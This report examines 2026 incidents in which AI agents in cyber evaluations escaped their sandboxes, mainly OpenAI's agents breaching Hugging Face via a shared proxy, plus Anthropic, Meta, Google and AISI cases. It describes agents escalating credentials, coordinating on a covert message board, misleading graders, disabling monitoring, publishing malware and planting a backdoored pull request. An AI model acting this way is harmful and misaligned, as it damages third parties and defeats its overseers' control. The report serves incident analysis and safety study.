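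OpenAI trained the research model in this environment. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" experimental model to 11 June. That model could use the proxy and read earlier models' notes.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym turned the shared credential into an administrator's credential. A flaw in the proxy's old function for renewing credentials meant it could return one with more authority than the agents were entitled to. The agents then created administrator accounts and installed extensions that let them run commands on the proxy. They used this access until 4 July.

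### An alert, an outage and a restart

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using the proxy as a message board and to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

It continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded the proxy late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the unauthorised accounts and extensions and took the proxy offline. They brought a rebuilt proxy online on 6 July, after removing the shared credential from new research work and blocking the functions they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI reported the credential flaw to JFrog and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

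These repairs closed the route the agents had used, but the proxy was still connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt proxy came online, agents reached the internet through it again. The proxy software had other flaws. In late July, Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes for a new version credited OpenAI with finding eight separate vulnerabilities.

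By the afternoon of 8 July the agents also had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names, which they could do without the shared credential. The rebuild had deleted the old messages. OpenAI notes that the agents that restarted the board ran on a research model it had trained while the first board existed, and thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to them.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem three times by then. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, the on-call staff learned of the board on 27 June, and responders found the administrator accounts on 5 July. Yet OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response in July did not know about the board or what the messages between agents meant. Information seems not to have passed from one team to the next, as with the security controls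 in the *CONTINUITY* paper. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### From the proxy to Hugging Face

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes, but this did not give them internet access. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to connect from its virtual machine, so it went through the proxy instead. EchoLeak had sent stolen data out of Microsoft Copilot in much the same way, through a Teams service on the browser's approved list.

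Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host material that would help with their tasks. They first gained a foothold outside OpenAI's network through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login requirement. The application ran CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym. One agent took control of the application, and agents then used it to send requests and run programs. Modal has confirmed that the agents compromised only this customer's application, not Modal's platform.

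On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. After confirming that the accounts could upload files, it posted the credentials on the message board, where agents working on other tasks could get them.

Up to this point, the agents could do only what ordinary Hugging Face users can. But Hugging Face has servers, known as workers, that automatically process the datasets users upload, for example to display the first rows. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a specially made dataset caused a worker to return its own settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. That afternoon, agents used a second flaw in the same service to run commands on a worker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also identifies dataset processing as the entry point. The second flaw resembles the one in Semantic Kernel's hotel search, where software ran part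 of its input as code.

### Inside Hugging Face's production systems

The workers belonged to clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator or machine-level access in several clusters. They did this mostly by using the credentials stored in each system they entered, which gave access to other systems, including databases, cloud accounts, the company's messaging platform and its private network.

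According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production dataset workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They obtained what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, though a more detailed passage describes this as read-only access to everything in it. In two other clusters, they could make changes and created containers to run their own programs. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

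Hugging Face allowed access to its code repositories only from its private network. The agents found a credential for that network and used it to connect the hijacked application at Modal. The application then counted as an internal machine, so the restriction no longer blocked it.

On 13 July, agents altered a private code repository, proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software and triggered the automatic build jobs. The change never reached a release. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. It also found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents had come close to the point in the pipeline from which someone released the malicious version of Cline, but they were looking for material for their test.

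*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published later in July. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up remote control |
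| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*), and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of them. The busiest day was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

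Hugging Face's count covers only the actions its investigators could recover from the logs of a sandbox the agents had used. According to SGGP, California alleges in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, reviewed the agents' behaviour independently. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

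### Other companies and OpenAI's own network

The agents also reached Hugging Face through a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, which stores software packages and images for its users. They found one user's credentials in a public archive, and from 9 to 13 July they used that user's account to store programs and stolen credentials. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond that account. The agents also relayed requests through a public web-testing service and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. Neither service had any connection with OpenAI's tests.

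Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, though OpenAI says this did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. From 9 July, an agent altered the proxy's stored copies so that a request for a trusted CyberGym image, a packaged system ready to run, would return one the agent controlled. The agent was trying to complete its task by running commands on the target machine in its own test. Khan had described a similar attack on Cline's shared cache. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the false image.

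On 13 July, agents ran code on the proxy itself and copied the key it used to sign administrator credentials, which let them issue new ones at will. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take over the machine running the proxy. They then gained administrator access to the whole cluster and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. They also created network connections that might have exposed part of the internal system to the internet.

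Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model. They found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the proxy's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Testing that model in a freshly built environment would not have revealed this, because the environment would not have contained the files another model had left behind.

### How OpenAI found out

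Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged a suspicious combination of them. Investigators then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack with similar filters, the cyber classifiers, turned off. Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

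When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of the proxy's cloud permissions, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them.

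The alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in was about damage to its own network, and it came six days after the agents' last recorded activity at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's cluster alone, the company might have taken longer to find the link. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories on the proxy that carried their messages. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and later removed the proxy from this research environment.

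### Unsolved tasks, persistence and a shared server

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cites impossible tasks in ExploitGym, a model that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Elsewhere in the report, it also blames the shared infrastructure.

The evidence on the tasks is striking. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved:

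(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be possible, although ExploitGym says that a fraction of its tasks may not be. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board. When OpenAI varied how much reasoning agents could do, those allowed more were more likely to take part in the board. This suggests that time mattered, but it doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty.

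OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, complicates this explanation by reporting that most of the agents already had the correct flag. They had obtained it through a shortcut that used ExploitGym's public code. Some had also read in the published paper that the grader checks whether an agent found the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. They wrote on the board that the flag alone might not be enough, and many kept working on Hugging Face for days after they had it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make this check, so the extra work could not raise their scores.

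OpenAI says that the agents often reasoned about how to pass the grader, and that this was one reason they were so persistent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already had answers to submit but expected the grader to reject them. Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have reduced the number of agents on the board, but an agent that had cheated on a solvable task could also have expected the grader to reject its answer.

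Some agents also tried to deceive the automated grader about how they had found their answers. OpenAI says it observed attempts to alter records of tool use, but none affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. It also says it found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers.

Persistence is a better explanation if it includes what the model learned in training. OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as one training run went on. Training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the environment where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. The research model therefore already had these habits when it started ExploitGym, regardless of the circumstances in July.

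The messages themselves also affected the agents. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but wrote in its reasoning that its task did not cover harm to real outside systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Like the orchestrators that Triedman and colleagues tested, OpenAI's agents gave weight to text from a source with no authority over them.

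The break-in was more unusual in its scale than in the behaviour behind it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on 12.6 per cent of its tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7.8 per cent, according to *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* by the blogger thezvi. For two earlier OpenAI models, the most common form of cheating was attacking a system other than the target. Most such attempts achieve little, but in July the agents succeeded and were able to tell each other how they had done it.

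The shared proxy is the best-supported cause. It carried the messages, gave the agents their first way onto the internet and stored material that later agents reused. After OpenAI repaired the proxy but left it connected, the agents got back onto the internet in less than two days. OpenAI can't show that removing the proxy would have been enough on its own, because it also stopped the tests and restricted the network at about the same time.

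People also chose to leave the proxy in place and to let the run continue after 27 June. OpenAI discloses both decisions but does not list them as causes. In July, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher quoted by Straight Arrow, had objected to describing an AI as "going rogue" because this shifts the blame from the experiment to the model. OpenAI's August report is much more open about the company's mistakes than the statements he criticised, but its summary of the causes still focuses on the models and their tasks.

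Outsiders can't yet check most of this explanation. OpenAI's account of the role of training is based on its own searches of its records. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators would need, among other things, to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also train a model without particular parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

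### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when agents use its production harness and instructions instead of the short, generic instructions it gives research models. One passage says the harness was ChatGPT's, and another says it was that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI may have tested both, or one passage may be wrong.

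OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. "Can fall" also suggests the best of several results, and without the starting rate or the number of runs, readers can't tell how many break-ins would remain. As an invented example, suppose that 20 per cent of agents compromised an outside system with the generic instructions and 0.2 per cent did so with the production harness. Among 1,000 agents, the expected number would fall from 200 to two. If the agents acted independently, there would still be an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them compromised an outside system (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). If they shared a message board, that agent could pass what it found to the rest.

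The comparison is more useful for deciding which safeguards a capability test has to do without. OpenAI had a reason to switch off the cyber classifiers, because they would have flagged the work ExploitGym requires. It is less clear why the agents had to run without instructions to stay within the bounds of their task. Such instructions needn't stop a model from attacking its assigned target, so the test could still measure the model's skill. They might lower the score of a model that cheats, but OpenAI wanted to measure whether models can find and exploit flaws themselves.

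OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI says its new system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from replaying a known event, and OpenAI had improved its searches for this kind of behaviour with the incident in mind. Staff would also have had to act on a warning. On 27 June they had a correct alert, understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue.

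### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main security lesson is that cutting off agents' direct internet access is not enough when they can reach a service that has it. The company no longer allows high-risk work even indirect access, apart from a controlled cache of web pages that some jobs need. Each sandbox for such work now runs in its own virtual machine. The sandbox and the cluster enforce network limits separately, so an agent that breaks out of one layer should still face the other's limits. OpenAI argues more generally for controls that don't depend on one another.

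OpenAI is also widening its security tests to look for flaws in supporting services and system configurations, rather than relying solely on tests of individual systems or controls. It plans to use its own models to attack its research environment regularly, because people keep changing the environment, and several changes that each seem unrelated to security can together create a gap.

The most important change for a case like 27 June is that OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if monitoring of the agents' reasoning raises a serious alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, understanding what the agents were doing would have been a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

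### The wider review and the California lawsuit

OpenAI then searched for other cases. By late September it had notified dozens of outside organisations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases agents had got past access controls or used exposed credentials. In others they had posted material on websites that someone then had to clean up. An update on 25 September added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI still ranks the July break-in as the most severe such case it has found, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

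On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these reports do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to SGGP.

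The complaint also cites newer findings, reported by OpenAI in October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This weakens the case for relying on monitoring as the main remedy, though Boone doesn't say whether the new system for reading agents' reasoning was affected.

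California claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), whereas OpenAI called it an "outlier". OpenAI's own chronology supports the state on one point. By 5 July the company knew that agents in an ExploitGym run had taken administrator control of the proxy, and it restarted the tests two days later with the proxy still in place. Another escape was foreseeable by then. A break-in at a particular outside company was less foreseeable, although agents had already used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May. No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. After July, other laboratories did review their own past tests.

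## Test environments left connected to the internet by mistake

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests for cases where models had reached the internet. It found signs of this the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI, Meta and Google have since confirmed similar cases. All of these incidents happened during tests in environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company that several AI developers use.

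OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws in a proxy to get onto the internet. Irregular's environments were already connected, although Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a secret text. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where the model could look for it. The models ran without the cyber classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, but they kept their safety training.

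Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six that had led to a break-in. Four of the six hit the same organisation. By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that adds a fourth incident, corrects some details and withdraws part of the July explanation.

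### A real company with a fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. The company's name was nearly the same as a real company's, and the test machine had direct internet access.

In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and came across the real company's web application, which had basic security weaknesses. The model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user account. Across the four runs, Opus 4.7 also took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

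### A malicious package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It found instructions for the company's staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but no package of that name existed there. The model decided to carry out a supply-chain attack by publishing a malicious package under that name and waiting for the company's machine to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether Irregular had intended this as the solution. But credentials the model had found during the exercise gave it access to the real internet, so it was using the real PyPI.

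The model needed an email address to open an account there, and it treated a phone number as necessary to get one. It tried to find money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number before it found a free email provider that worked. After settling on the plan, it took more than 1,300 actions to publish the package.

PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials to the package, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The company had no connection to the test, and the model had no prior information about it. The access depended on a second isolation failure, because the company's machine for running suspicious code held credentials that worked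 on another system.

### Two targets that disappeared

The third incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It reached its assigned target through a gateway, and the target machine had internet access. After 24 hours the test environment automatically shut the target down while the model was still working on it. The model searched for it, scanning roughly 9,000 other targets, and mistook some neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's application using SQL injection and credentials from an exposed debugging page, then downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

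The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and seven further attempts also failed. It then got out by the same route as the research model and entered a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its token budget.

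Anthropic's first review had missed this run because it relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security, and had used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

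The models reached the internet in three ways. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 used credentials from the exercise, and the other two models went through the machines they were supposed to attack. A tester who checked only whether the model's own machine could open a web page might have found the direct connection but missed the other routes.

### When the target looked real

Anthropic tested what influenced the models by restarting them from points in the transcripts of the first three incidents, changing what they had just seen, and counting how often they continued. These replays are controlled experiments, although the researchers had to simulate the replies from other machines. The fourth incident was discovered too late to be replayed.

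| Model | How it described the target | What it did in the incident | Result of replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Part of the exercise | Continued until its budget ran out | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs | A notice forbidding access cut actions against the company from 69% to 23% |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Continued until the session timed out | Stopped using the real PyPI only after an unambiguous statement that it was real |
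| Research model | A copy of the internet, later real | Stopped | Stopped in 5.5% of replays |

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference in the replays, because the model treated even a real company as a legitimate target. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75 per cent of cases. When they then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that no one had. A direct instruction from the operator to stay away stopped the model completely.

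Mythos 5 considered early on whether it was on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the year shown on the machines, 2026, as a sign of staging. When security scanners began installing the package, it treated them as part of the exercise too.

Anthropic showed the same evidence to other copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model in the incident had done so for only 1 per cent. In replays starting just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, it wrote that the target might be real about 11 per cent of the time, and about 88 per cent of the time when given stronger evidence. But it acted against outside systems in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without the stronger evidence.

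The research model did at least spend a long time testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that someone had copied the whole of it. It eventually decided to stop. When Anthropic restarted it from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases, which makes the original decision less reassuring. It might have stopped later in many of the other cases, but Anthropic can't tell.

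Telling the research model that it could give up without penalty if the environment had failed worked much better. It then always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times. A working way to end the task might therefore have prevented both incidents in which the target disappeared.

### What OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed

OpenAI's case closely resembles the one with Opus 4.7. Irregular notified the company on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a statement on 4 August that a model had attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. The model had been told it had no internet access. It exploited a basic vulnerability, then found credentials and used them on the same site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

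OpenAI doesn't say which model this was. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, but OpenAI's statement names Sol only in connection with a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute.

On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a model internet access, in a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026). The spokesperson said the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Mann, citing an unnamed source, also reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter with questions about how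 Meta contains its models and who authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

Google's case dates from May but became public only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* gives the *Journal*'s details. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two, Gemini searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public code repositories, and used them. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information from any of the three.

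Google says Gemini stopped by itself each time. It also says it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety measures had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that Google doesn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

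Gemini stopped only after it had guessed a password and used strangers' credentials, though stopping then was better than continuing. Anthropic's experience is also a reason to be cautious about Google's claim. In July, Anthropic presented the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but the replays later suggested that the decision was partly luck. The press accounts of Google's case don't mention a comparable test.

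### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the scenario whose fictional target shared its name with a real site. The scenario was meant to test whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular normally checks that fictional names don't belong to real companies or websites, but it missed this match, which it attributes to "human oversight". The model's instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in most runs the models stayed there. In a handful of runs, they went to the real site, where security was so poor that most leading models could break in easily.

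Irregular says that several of its customers' models attacked this site, so the laboratories' disclosures probably overlap, and adding up the organisations in each would count some of them twice. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the real site with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

Irregular says nobody noticed the attacks on real systems because they usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and because ordinary monitoring tools flag almost everything in a hacking test, where attacks are expected. Customers also typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular has since switched off the affected test. It plans more manual review, new checks of names before each run and a white paper on safe testing.

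Some of Irregular's claims are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that later disclosures concern the same underlying problem. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario and that the fourth came from another challenge. The matching name explains only the Opus 4.7 case, while the common factor in all four incidents was internet access.

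Neither company fully explains how that access came about. Anthropic mentions both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. Irregular may have connected some environments on purpose without the laboratories knowing, or someone may have chosen a wrong setting. Better documentation would help in the first case, and testing the actual connections would help in the second.

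Woodward, an outside critic, told the cybersecurity news site The Record that Irregular's post gives no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. An Irregular spokesperson had earlier stressed that there was no sandbox escape or "sophisticated cyber action", which The Record pointed out is hard to reconcile with the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went. Both descriptions can be true. The models didn't need to break out because the connection was open, but Mythos 5 did a lot of work afterwards. EDRM (2026) also argues for distinguishing sandbox escapes from cases where models act outside their task.

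### Operational failure or model failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models to attack a target and given them a false description of their environment. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website does not prove that a target is real. Anthropic also thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope.

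The opposing view is that a model should stop when what it sees contradicts its briefing, even if it concludes that its target is probably simulated. People make mistakes in briefings, and strangers are the ones harmed if the model carries on. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent when a researcher asked why it was going ahead. Even a 2 per cent chance of publishing malware on a registry that most Python developers use is a good reason to stop.

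Anthropic has since moved much closer to this view. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing a task. It still maintains that isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents.

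The best evidence that the model matters comes from a test in which Anthropic ran different models through the same type of scenario, simulated capture-the-flag tasks that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting a malicious package, in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably too high because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also correctly believed that they were in a simulation. But neither problem easily explains such a large difference between models in the same test.

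Training probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them partly on impossible tasks, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the other version, which staff found more usable and which did only slightly worse in alignment tests. Anthropic now calls that choice a mistake, though it hasn't found a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

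Mythos 5's reasoning also weakened a separate safeguard. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

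Anthropic's July label is therefore correct about the first cause and the most dependable fix, since an isolated network protects outsiders however badly a model reasons, but it doesn't describe the whole failure. The same tendencies could cause harm wherever a model is stuck on a task and the limits are unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a May 2026 METR report that had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes.

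METR is now investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and staff. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate and covers the use of AI in the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### What six runs in 141,006 can measure

The six runs were about 0.004 per cent of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic selected those runs because it thought a model could have reached the internet, but many of them, perhaps most, may never have had a working connection. A run without a connection can't end in a break-in at an outside company, however reckless the model is, so including such runs makes the models look safer.

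The share of connected runs that led to a break-in would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't say how many runs were connected. To use invented totals, the six would be 0.3 per cent of 2,000 connected runs but 3 per cent of 200. Four of the six came from one scenario, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it ran that scenario either.

The fourth incident can't be added to give a rate of seven in 141,006, because it came from transcripts outside the original set. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the later search would be even more misleading, since that search covered much material unrelated to hacking. Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations" has the same weakness as Anthropic's, and Irregular doesn't give either number used to calculate it.

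Run length matters too. Anthropic's seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models usually left the exercise late, after the intended route had failed. Including many short runs would lower the average rate at which models left the exercise, but would provide little evidence about long runs.

The number of laboratories is also a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google have since brought the total to four laboratories, but the cases at Irregular come from one supplier and, in part, from one badly chosen name. They are better evidence of how far one supplier's mistake can spread than of how often laboratories make such mistakes independently.

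## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of attacks on outside software projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Irregular's test environments were connected by mistake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. In September, AISI reported that it had simulated similar attacks without putting any real project at risk. OpenAI's newest model completed the simulated attack in more than a quarter of runs.

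### Open internet access and a sandbox that held

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the July evaluation, which compared an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can attack machines without harming anyone. The institute tested seven models on the two ranges, with 122 runs in total. According to OpenAI, each agent had to compromise three connected environments and retrieve a flag.

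The institute switched off the cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had in its own tests. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not cover what they could do on the internet.

Each agent ran in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems. AISI found no agent that broke out of its sandbox or tried to. The agents didn't need to, because they could already reach the public websites where they caused trouble. The institute had not expected a model to use ordinary web access to deceive people.

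### A stranger's repository

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a GitHub repository whose name contained a word from the range's fictional theme. The repository led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Neither developer had anything to do with the test. The agent reasoned that if it could alter the software one of them maintained, an automatic update might install the altered version on a machine inside the range.

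It then opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer can accept or reject. The change contained a working bug fix and hidden malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted it, the code would have compromised people working on the project and, through the project's release process, anyone who later downloaded the program. In the Cline case, a malicious release did reach users.

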